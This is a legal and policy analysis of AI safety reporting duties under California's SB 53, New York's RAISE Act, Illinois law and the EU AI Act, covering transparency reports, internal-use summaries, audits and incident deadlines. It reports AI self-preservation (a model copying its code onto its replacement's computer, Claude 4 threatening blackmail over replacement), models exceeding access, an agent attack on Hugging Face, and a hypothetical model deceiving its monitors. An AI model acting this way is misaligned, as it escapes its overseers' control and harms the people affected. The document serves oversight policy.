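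Google faced a dispute of this kind within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations, according to Gallagher in the group's newsletter. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also carried out further safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

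A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Google said the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the new model had first appeared in Deep Think the previous week (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Gallagher concludes that users appear to have had an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to evaluations of the previous model.

Google's statement about the shared core supports that conclusion but does not prove that the two products used the same model. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first answer. Gallagher bases the complaint on Google's safety framework, in which Google promises evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities, not on SB 53. To show that a report was late under SB 53, someone would have to prove that the updated Deep Think contained a new or substantially modified model, that the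 model was above the computing threshold, and that nothing Google had already published covered it. If all three were true, Google's further evaluations would not be a defence, because the law requires a developer to publish a summary of its assessments by release.

Outsiders can also find it hard to tell when a report was published. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives its publication date only as "February 2026" and says Google may update its model cards from time to time. SB 53 requires a report to include the model's release date, but not its own publication date.

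The Midas Project's better-known complaint, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, concerns safeguards rather than a late or missing report. OpenAI published the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* with the model in February 2026. In it, the company announced that it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability for the first time, as a precaution, since it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project alleges that this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

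Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The company said that its framework was ambiguously worded and that the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such ability, although the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

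The complaint is therefore about whether OpenAI followed its framework and described its compliance honestly, which SB 53 covers under separate rules. The transparency report serves mainly as evidence. Gallagher notes that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Critics could object within days because the company had to publish its reasoning at launch. But the model was already out by then, and no independent body had to settle the disagreement before release. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models.

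Outsiders cannot find late Model Reports in the EU in the same way, because those reports go to the AI Office. They can check the training data summaries that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish. In AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, researchers found 39 of these summaries and judged, in a preliminary analysis, that another 20 models should have had one. They mostly graded the summaries C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness.

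## Recurring reports on internal use and safety frameworks

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and it does not have to publish a report about the model during that time. The three state laws cover this period with recurring deadlines. By default, a large frontier developer must send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months. It must also review its safety framework every year, and Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028.

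### Evidence on risks from internal use

A model that its developer uses internally may have access to the company's code, its computers and the training of its successor, and customers may not notice if something goes wrong. Each of the state laws specifically requires the safety framework to cover the risk that a model circumvents the company's oversight.

California's legislators had some experimental evidence of this danger. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its code into the computer meant for the new version. In another, researchers told Anthropic's Claude 4 that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model indicated it would blackmail the engineer. The committee noted that both results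 came from research settings and that experts disagreed considerably about the risk.

The evidence has grown stronger since SB 53 passed. Ziosi and colleagues write that within a year, models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. They also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which would happen largely through internal use.

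### The three-month summary

SB 53 requires the developer to send the summary to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and to cover "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk that internal use creates. The law does not prescribe the contents, so a developer has no express duty to name the model or explain what staff allow it to do. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that links to the reporting portal, repeats the statute without adding guidance.

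The law also sets no date for the first summary. If the count starts on 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, the first summaries were due around the end of March. Perhaps only a few companies had to send one. In late January, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer.

New York and Illinois copied the duty but changed some of the rules around it:

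| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Schedule other than three months | Developer chooses, if reasonable | Developer requests, office must agree | Developer proposes, agency probably must agree |
| Express power to pass summaries to other public bodies | No | Yes | No |
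| Yearly report to legislators can draw on summaries | No provision for it | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, from 2029 |

In California, a developer that prefers to report every six months only has to tell the office in writing. If the office objected, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the schedule was unreasonable. New York's office can refuse the schedule without going to court.

The Illinois text is less clear. It lets the developer specify another schedule and communicate it "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". A developer could argue that the agency has to agree only to the updates, not to the schedule itself. Morrison Foerster reads the agreement requirement as applying to the schedule. That reading is more plausible, because an agency that could not refuse a schedule would seem to have little reason to approve updates to it.

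### A quarter without an assessment

Legal commentators describe the duty differently, and most don't discuss whether it applies to a developer that made no assessment that quarter. The National Law Review says large developers must report a risk assessment every three months, and the Institute for Law & AI lists "quarterly risk assessment summaries" among their duties. Both suggest something is due every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) keeps the statute's phrase "any assessment", which suggests the duty covers only assessments a developer has made.

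The text supports the narrower reading. "Every three months" sets how often a developer sends summaries, not how often it assesses risk, and a company cannot summarise an assessment it never made. The legislature could have required quarterly assessments but did not. None of the three laws requires a company to confirm that it has nothing to report.

But the word "any" also widens the duty. A transparency report has to summarise only the assessments that the developer made under its safety framework, while the three-month summary has no such limit. If a security team writes a memo on whether a coding agent could escape the company's monitoring in a way that creates a catastrophic risk, the memo may count even though the framework did not require it.

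The framework duties make it difficult for a developer to avoid assessments altogether. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". That review makes little sense unless an assessment exists by then. The developer must also follow its framework. If the developer commits in its framework to an assessment in March and skips it, it has violated the framework, even though it has no summary to send.

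None of the laws specifies how often a developer must assess internal use, or defines "extensively". A framework that promises one assessment for each new model would probably be lawful, and could leave some quarters with nothing to report. The California Legislature told courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which is a good reason to reject a framework with no real plan for assessing internal use. But even interpreted liberally, the duty to send summaries does not require a developer to make assessments every three months.

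The gap is wider in Illinois in 2027, before the state's framework duty begins, at least for a company that has no framework for California or New York. A developer with nothing to summarise would still be wise to tell the state so, because officials otherwise can't know whether it had nothing to report that quarter or missed the deadline.

### The yearly review and the 30-day rule

All three states require a large developer to review its framework "at least once per year" and to update it "as appropriate". The laws do not specify whether a year means 12 months or a calendar year. If it means a calendar year, a company could review its framework in January 2027 and not again until December 2028, 23 months later. The developer does not have to publish the result of a review or announce that one took place. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would also require yearly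 reviews, according to the National Law Review.

If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For example, if a company raises its threshold for "extensive" internal use on 1 April 2027, so that fewer models need a review, it must publish the revised framework and its reasons by 1 May.

Under the statutes, the 30-day period starts only when a developer makes a material change to its framework. A different National Law Review summary says that developers must update the framework within 30 days of any material change, which could suggest that a new danger or much wider use of a model also starts the period. A company could give a model to ten times as many staff without having to revise its framework, unless the framework lists such growth as a reason for an update. The laws require frameworks to describe any such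 criteria but let companies choose them.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois requires someone outside the company to check that it meets these duties. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

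From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. A company that first becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029 has 90 days, until 1 April, to comply. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

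The required audit covers all of Section 10 of the Act, including the three-month summary, although Morrison Foerster describes it as a check on the framework requirements. An auditor can therefore check whether the company made the assessments it promised and summarised them for the state. The audit does not cover incident reporting, because that is in Section 15.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and must send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general.

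The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company could apparently hire its first auditor on 1 December 2028, receive the report on 15 March 2029 and publish it by 14 April, more than 15 months after the duty began. The auditor tests whether the company followed its own framework, not whether the framework was strict enough. A company that fails to have the audit done can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

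### What the state knows before a release

Suppose a large developer reports every three months and sends a summary on 31 March 2027. The next day, hundreds of its engineers start using a new frontier model throughout their work. The company releases the model on 2 August. What the state knows in between depends on when the company finished its assessment of the new model:

| Date | Event | Assessment finished before the March summary | Assessment finished just after the March summary |
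|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Summary sent | State has a summary of the expected risks | State has nothing about the model |
| 1 April | Heavy internal use begins | No new information | Still nothing |
| 30 June | Next summary due | Results of any further assessments | First summary, after 90 days of heavy use |
| 2 August | Release | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| 30 September | Next summary due | Assessments made since June | Assessments made since June |

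If the company follows the order that the framework rules imply, it finishes the assessment before heavy use begins, and the state may learn of the risks a day in advance. If the company instead signs off the assessment a few hours after sending its March summary, it also meets the deadline, but the state learns of the risks three months later.

A six-month schedule could make the delay even longer. After the March summary, the next would be due on 30 September, 59 days after the release. The state would learn about the model from the company's public website before it received the confidential report.

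If an incident met the legal definition, the developer would have to report it to the state much sooner. The table also assumes that the summaries identify the model, which the laws do not expressly require.

### How much models improve between reports

Three months is a long time in AI development. One measure of progress is the length of task that leading models can complete reliably, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, the growth over a period of t months is:

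growth = 2^(t/4)

| Interval | Duty | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Incident report in New York and Illinois | 1.02 times |
| 30 days | Publication of a changed framework | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | Internal-use summary | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | Regular Model Report update under the EU code | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | Framework review and Illinois audit | 8 times |

If the best models can complete a ten-hour task when a developer sends one summary, they can complete a task of about 17 hours by the time it sends the next. An assessment made just after one summary goes out also takes three months to reach the state, and may remain the latest on file for another three. Over those six months, the length of task the best models can complete grows 2.8 times.

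These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. If it were seven months, growth between summaries would be about 1.3 times. A model can also become able to work for longer without becoming more likely to evade control, so task length does not measure danger. Within a single company, models improve in jumps. Staff may use the same model for five months and then switch overnight to a much better one, which suggests that a report tied to the switch would be more useful than more frequent reports.

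### Arguments for and against periodic reports

The main reason to require reports on a fixed schedule is that internal use may not involve any event that could trigger a deadline. A release has a date, and an incident report is due only after something goes wrong and somebody notices. But a company that gradually gives a model more access to its systems may never reach an obvious point at which to warn the state. Regular summaries also let officials compare one quarter with the last and ask what changed.

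Critics can reply that a warning three months late is of little use. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not require companies to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. That is true of immediate warnings, but a danger identified in an internal-use assessment should appear in the next summary. SB 53's reference to "written updates, as appropriate" probably does not require earlier warnings, because it follows the words about the schedule and most naturally means changes to that schedule.

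A state could keep the three-month summary and also require one when a company decides to use a new model extensively. Companies must already describe how they review their assessments at that point, so the extra work would be small. New York's office might add this requirement under the power the New York State Senate gave it to consider new reporting requirements.

Whether the summaries should be confidential is harder to judge. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made internal-use assessments public. The legislature's stated reason for secrecy is that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A detailed account of how a model might evade monitoring could help an attacker, but the same concern applies to transparency reports, which the law makes public with redactions allowed. California could at least publish anonymised findings from the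 summaries, as it must for incidents.

The state also depends on the developer's account of its own risks, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express right to see the full assessment. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk does extend beyond public documents, and California protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of SB 53 to the authorities, according to the Institute for Law & AI. These protections work best against lies and missing documents. An honest but superficial assessment might violate neither rule, and an official would need technical knowledge to recognise it. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined the office.

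In California, even a prompt and candid summary may not lead to any action. The Institute for Law & AI says the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. SB 53 expressly allows the office to forward incident reports and employees' reports to legislators, the governor and federal agencies, but does not expressly allow it to forward internal-use summaries. The law also requires the office to limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. New York's office can send the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

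## Incident reports: how many hours or days, and where the numbers come from

The state laws let a developer wait three months before summarising the risks of internal use, but they allow far less time to report an incident. California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states also require a notice within 24 hours.

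The EU's AI Act doesn't set a number of days for reporting incidents that involve systemic-risk models. The EU code of practice sets four deadlines, depending on the harm.

| Rule | What has happened | Time limit | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
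| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An authority suited to the danger, such as the police |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
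| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | As under the Act |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | As under the Act |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days | As under the Act |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | As under the Act |
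| EU code, follow-up | Incident still unresolved | At least every four weeks after the first report | As under the Act |
| EU code, final report | Incident resolved | 60 days after resolution | As under the Act |

The state reports are short, and a developer can complete one without knowing what caused the incident. The enacted text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, requires the date of the incident, the reasons it meets the legal definition, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The reporting forms in all three states also include the question about internal use.

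Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires developers to send the ordinary report to both the agency and the attorney general.

### Who gets the 24-hour notice

The laws require the developer to send the 24-hour notice to an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. If a model has helped someone who is about to release a pathogen, the police and a public health department would both be reasonable choices. If a model is attacking a hospital's computers, the FBI might be better placed to help.

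A company has to make this choice within a day, probably while trying to contain the danger. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the July 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to publish in advance whom they would notify of an incident and how quickly. The final laws only require a large developer's framework to cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so a company can leave out the contact list, though it would still be wise to have one.

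The notice must also be "as required by law", even though this law itself creates the requirement. The phrase is probably a reminder that other laws may also determine whom the developer has to tell. If it meant that developers had to give notice only when another law already required it, the 24-hour rule would add nothing.

It is less clear whether a developer that has given the 24-hour notice must still file the ordinary report. In the codified text of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule. New York copied this wording. A developer could therefore argue that the 24-hour notice replaces the ordinary report.

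Some official summaries support that argument. In a later analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that developers must report within 15 days "unless" there is an imminent threat, in which case they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The Illinois Senate Democrats, the party of the Illinois bill's sponsor, similarly present 72 hours and 24 hours as alternatives in their press release *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

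The better reading is that the developer must make both reports. "Subject to" normally determines which of two conflicting rules applies. These rules don't conflict, because a company can call the police on Tuesday and write to the Office of Emergency Services the following week. The committee's sentence is also an imprecise guide to the statute, because in it the 15 days run from the incident, while under the statute they run from the incident's discovery.

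If the urgent notice replaced the ordinary report, a developer could inform a county sheriff of the most dangerous incidents and never tell the Office of Emergency Services. The sheriff would have no duty under SB 53 to pass the information on. That would be a strange result, because the office must review incident reports and publish anonymised findings from them every year, starting in 2027.

Illinois avoids most of this difficulty by leaving out the words "subject to". Its 72-hour rule covers "any" critical safety incident, and the 24-hour rule follows in a separate sentence.

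### One general duty in the AI Act, four limits in the code

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The Act does not define this in hours or days. The acceptable delay presumably depends on how serious the harm is, how much the provider knows and whether an early warning could still help.

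The EU AI Office's code sets specific time limits for signatories to report incidents, starting when they become aware of their model's involvement. These limits are in days, while those for Model Reports are in business days, so weekends seem to count for incidents. The code allows a late report in "exceptional circumstances".

Some incidents fall under more than one limit. If a model is involved in a cyberattack on a hospital and a patient dies, the signatory must report the breach within five days and the death within ten. If it learned of its model's role in both at the same time, its first report would be due within five days, or within two if the attack also caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

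The first report under the code requires more detail than any of the state reports. It must give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, and the model involved, and describe the material that shows the model's involvement. It must also describe the signatory's response and any action the signatory recommends to the authorities. The signatory only has to provide this information to the best of its knowledge, and it notes in the report what it does not yet know.

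The analysis of the root cause can wait. So can any patterns from the company's monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. Suppose a signatory becomes aware on Wednesday 3 March 2027 that its model took part in a serious cyberattack, and resolves the incident on 10 May:

- The first report is due by 8 March.
- If the signatory files on that day, updates are due by 5 April and 3 May.
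- The final report, with the root cause, is due by 9 July.

The 60 days for the final report start only once the incident is resolved. A signatory that takes a year to resolve an incident can therefore postpone its final report, but it has to update the AI Office every four weeks until then. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the signatory can cover them in its reports on the first, as long as it meets the first incident's deadlines.

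A provider that has not signed the code, such as Meta, must still report without undue delay, but the code's deadlines of two, five, ten and 15 days do not bind it. If it reported a power-grid failure on the fourth day, it would not automatically be late, but the Commission could reasonably ask why it needed twice the two days its competitors had agreed to.

Signatories do not get complete protection either, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Its limits are also the latest permissible dates, so a signatory that had all the facts about a death on the first day but waited until the tenth to report them might meet the code's limit and still have delayed unduly.

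### Medical devices and the EU's numbers

Three of the code's four time limits also appear in Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers a different group of companies, the providers of "high-risk" AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. The same three appear in the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to report serious incidents involving products such as pacemakers.

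| Limit | EU code | Article 73, as adopted in 2024 | Medical Device Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | Serious threat to public health |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| 10 days | Death | Death | Death, or an unanticipated serious decline in a person's health |
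| 15 days | Other listed harms | Other serious incidents | Other serious incidents |

The match between the AI Office's code and Article 73 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The code uses the same three deadlines, attaches the two shorter ones to the same harms, and describes infrastructure disruption in nearly the same words. But it does not name Article 73 as a source. For incident reporting, it cites Article 55(1) and two recitals, none of which gives a number of days.

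The link between Article 73 and the medical rules is also an inference, though a strong one. Both let a company submit an incomplete report on time and complete it later. Article 73, as adopted, mentions the Medical Device Regulation, but only to limit double reporting by makers of AI-based medical devices. Its drafters clearly knew the medical rules, but they did not state in the Act that they took the numbers from them.

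The five-day limit, which has no counterpart in either law, is the code's main departure from the pattern. It covers cases where a product is copied and stolen, or copies itself out of the company's control, which medical regulators had little reason to worry about.

### Where the American numbers come from

None of the three state laws includes a reason for its deadline figures. California's 15-day limit was already in the July 2025 version of SB 53, and the Assembly committee's summary of the bill includes the limit but no reason for it. Under that version, developers would have reported to the attorney general, and the definition of an incident was wider. It covered, for example, any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. Legislators later changed the recipient and narrowed the definition but kept the 15-day limit.

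American drug companies also have 15 calendar days to report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration, and Article 73 of the AI Act sets a 15-day deadline for most serious incidents. California could have modeled its 15-day deadline on either rule, but the matching length alone does not show that it did.

The Assembly committee added the 24-hour notice to SB 53 in July 2025, as part of a package of amendments that it attributed as a whole to recommendations by the governor's working group on frontier AI. New York and Illinois then copied the notice almost word for word.

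The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive also has a 24-hour limit, but it applies to any significant incident. A covered company sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and usually a final report within a month of that notification, all to the same cybersecurity authorities. The American 24-hour notice applies only when lives are in imminent danger, and it may go to a body that does not receive the ordinary report. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, mentions NIS2 alongside Illinois's 72-hour rule as context, and the comparison should be used only for that.

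The 72-hour limit is easier to trace because its wording is distinctive. It was already a common limit for reporting data breaches and cyberattacks when the states wrote their AI laws. Since 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has required organisations to notify authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach (Fortune, 2022). New York's cybersecurity regulation for banks, insurers and other financial companies, first issued in 2017, gave them 72 hours "from a determination" that a cybersecurity event had occurred. Under CIRCIA, a 2022 federal law, operators of critical infrastructure are to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred.

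Under the New York State Senate's final text of RAISE, the 72 hours run either "from a determination" that an incident has occurred or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The first phrase matches the state's cybersecurity regulation, and the second resembles CIRCIA. The Department of Financial Services, which enforces the cybersecurity regulation, will also receive the AI reports. New York's negotiators therefore probably borrowed at least the phrase about a determination, although RAISE cites neither law.

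Bores, who sponsored the bill, also compared it to cybersecurity law. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he likened it to existing laws under which companies run security programmes, document them and notify authorities of breaches. His comparison covers the whole scheme and doesn't explain where the 72 hours came from. *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, a commentary by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, specifically describes the timeline as similar to that for reporting cybersecurity breaches.

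A closer precedent in AI legislation is SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to report AI safety incidents within 72 hours, the limit New York now uses. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also used SB 1047's phrase about facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, so California's 15-day limit is longer than the one he first proposed.

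### How New York kept 72 hours

New York came close to adopting California's 15-day deadline. On 9 December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul sent legislators a marked-up copy of RAISE with the whole text crossed out. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that she had replaced it with wording much like SB 53's, including a 15-day limit unless there was an imminent risk of death. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), which also relied on people who had seen the document, described the new text as nearly verbatim from SB 53.

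A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill that the legislature has already passed. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill, and legislators then pass a second one, called a chapter amendment, to make the changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains this procedure and notes that Governor Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto RAISE if she could not replace its text. The threat gave her leverage, because a veto would probably have left the sponsors without a law that year.

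The sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had treated California's law as a minimum for New York, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). The talks at first seemed to reach a stalemate. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the legislators won back the 72-hour deadline, a duty to report on reasonable belief, more detailed safety frameworks, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

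The sponsors did not recover everything. City & State reports that RAISE as passed would have gone a little further on incidents by also requiring companies to report if they believed a threat was imminent. The sponsors also lost the ban on releasing unsafe models. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and a developer that breaks the law again now faces up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

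City & State does not explain why the governor gave way on the deadline. Industry groups had pressed for a law closer to California's, but that does not show how much the deadline mattered to them. The shorter limit may have been an easy concession because it required no new definition, and a company that already had to write an incident report for California could send much the same document to New York earlier. A ban on releases, by contrast, would have changed what companies were allowed to sell.

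Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December. The announcement, quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), described the law as creating "a unified benchmark" with California, although New York's reporting limit was one-fifth as long as California's. Legislators introduced the agreed replacement text in January, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026.

The bill signed in December and the text that replaced it both allow 72 hours to report an incident, so New York never formally had a 15-day rule. The amendment changed the recipient of the reports, which was the attorney general in the original bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists New York's shorter reporting time among the remaining differences between New York and California, along with New York's disclosure statements and higher fines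 for repeated violations.

### A fast report or a full one

A company that reports an incident quickly will rarely have had time to understand what happened. In the earlier example, on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer's security staff read logs showing that a model had deceived the company's monitoring systems. By Thursday, when the New York report is due, they might know which model was involved and what it did on one occasion. By 16 March, California's deadline, they might also know how long the deception had gone on, what in the training had caused it, and whether other models did the same.

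The case for the Thursday report is that officials can still act on it. They could ask whether the company has restricted the model, or warn other developers that use similar training methods. By 16 March, the company will have made most of the important decisions without their input.

Congress considered this trade-off when it wrote CIRCIA. PubKGroup's *Congressional Committees Drafting Cyber Breach Reporting Mandates* describes a Senate Intelligence Committee draft with a 24-hour limit. A proposal from the Senate's homeland security committee would have let CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, choose a limit between 72 and 168 hours. The final limit of 72 hours is three times the Intelligence Committee's figure and the shortest that the homeland security committee's proposal allowed. It looks more like a political compromise than a measurement of how long an investigation takes.

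Some lawyers thought 24 hours was far too short. BCLP's *Partner in Law360 on Proposed Breach Report Law* (2021) quotes the leader of the law firm's US data privacy and security team, who argued that companies know very little after a day. The team leader warned that if companies also face a penalty for not reporting, the government should expect "a sea of noise" with almost no useful information in it.

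This objection is weaker against the AI laws than against CIRCIA. Cybersecurity rules cover many companies that are constantly attacked, while few companies train frontier models. The states also define a critical safety incident narrowly, so a developer that reports promptly is unlikely to overwhelm an office with reports. The objection is stronger for deception by a model, because staff have to judge whether the behaviour materially increased a catastrophic risk. Three days may not be enough to decide that, and a cautious company would report cases that turn out to be harmless.

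The objection doesn't apply well to the 24-hour notice either. The police can try to stop an attack without knowing why a model helped someone plan it. A company can give them a location, a name and a description of the threat after a few hours, and save the technical explanation for the ordinary report.

Whether the first report is public also affects how much a company can safely write in it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose a cyberattack publicly within four business days of determining that it is material. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Private sector stakeholders share insights on proposed cyber incident reporting rule* (2024), a witness from the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, was concerned that with confidential reports due at 72 hours and public ones soon after, CISA would have perhaps 24 hours to turn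 the confidential information into something useful.

Her example supports early reports, provided that they stay confidential for long enough. The state AI laws protect confidentiality better, because all three exempt incident reports from public records requests and none requires the developer to announce the incident a day later.

These are the views of practitioners with a stake in the rules, and they do not measure how often early reports were wrong or how much harm they prevented. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that the White House's national cyber director still wanted to check whether the existing reporting rules worked and whether they were too burdensome.

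An early report is also of little use if nobody acts on it. The three state laws require officials to review incident reports and allow them to pass the reports on, but set no deadline for either. By contrast, a bill introduced in Congress by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas would give AI companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters. The department would then have 48 hours to inform Congress about the most serious threats.

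### Amended reports

A law can ease the trade-off by letting developers file a short report first and a better one later. In all three states, a developer that discovers more about an incident after filing its first report "may file an amended report". The company in the example can send New York four short answers on Thursday and add the cause two weeks later.

But amending the report is optional, so a developer that learns the cause of an incident on the tenth day has no express duty under these provisions to share it. New York and Illinois shortened California's deadline from 15 days to three without strengthening the rule on updates. The lack of a duty matters more in those two states, because an earlier report will usually leave out more.

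New York already had a stricter rule for financial companies. Its cybersecurity regulation requires them to keep updating the Department of Financial Services as they learn of material changes or new information. The department's new AI office could probably use its rulemaking power to add a similar requirement, and it would be sensible to do so. The EU code already calls for updates and a final report from its signatories.

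Developers have some protection when they report early, because the ban on false statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. For example, a company might report on Thursday that one copy of the model was involved, then find out the next week that there were 50. It would not have broken the law if it had good reason to believe its first figure.

The consequences are less clear if the company then keeps quiet. It made the original statement honestly, and the word "may" suggests that it need not amend the report. The attorney general could argue that a company misleads the state if it keeps relying on a figure it knows is wrong, for example by repeating it when officials ask questions. Filing the amended report would avoid that argument and should take little work once the company has finished its own investigation.

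## What counts as an incident and when the count starts

A developer must report an event only if it fits the law's definition of an incident. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as the most notorious cyber incident involving OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. But according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

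### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 and the RAISE Act list the same four kinds of event:

| Kind of incident | What has to happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering | Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them | Death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
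| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises | Probably more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Because of the injury requirement, a developer doesn't have to report most thefts of weights, at least at first. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights on 1 March 2027 and the developer notices the next day. The developer has a serious security breach but no critical safety incident. On 1 September, someone uses the stolen copy to plan an attack that injures a bystander. The developer may now have a critical safety incident, but this is six months after a warning would have been most useful, and it may never find out that the attacker used its model.

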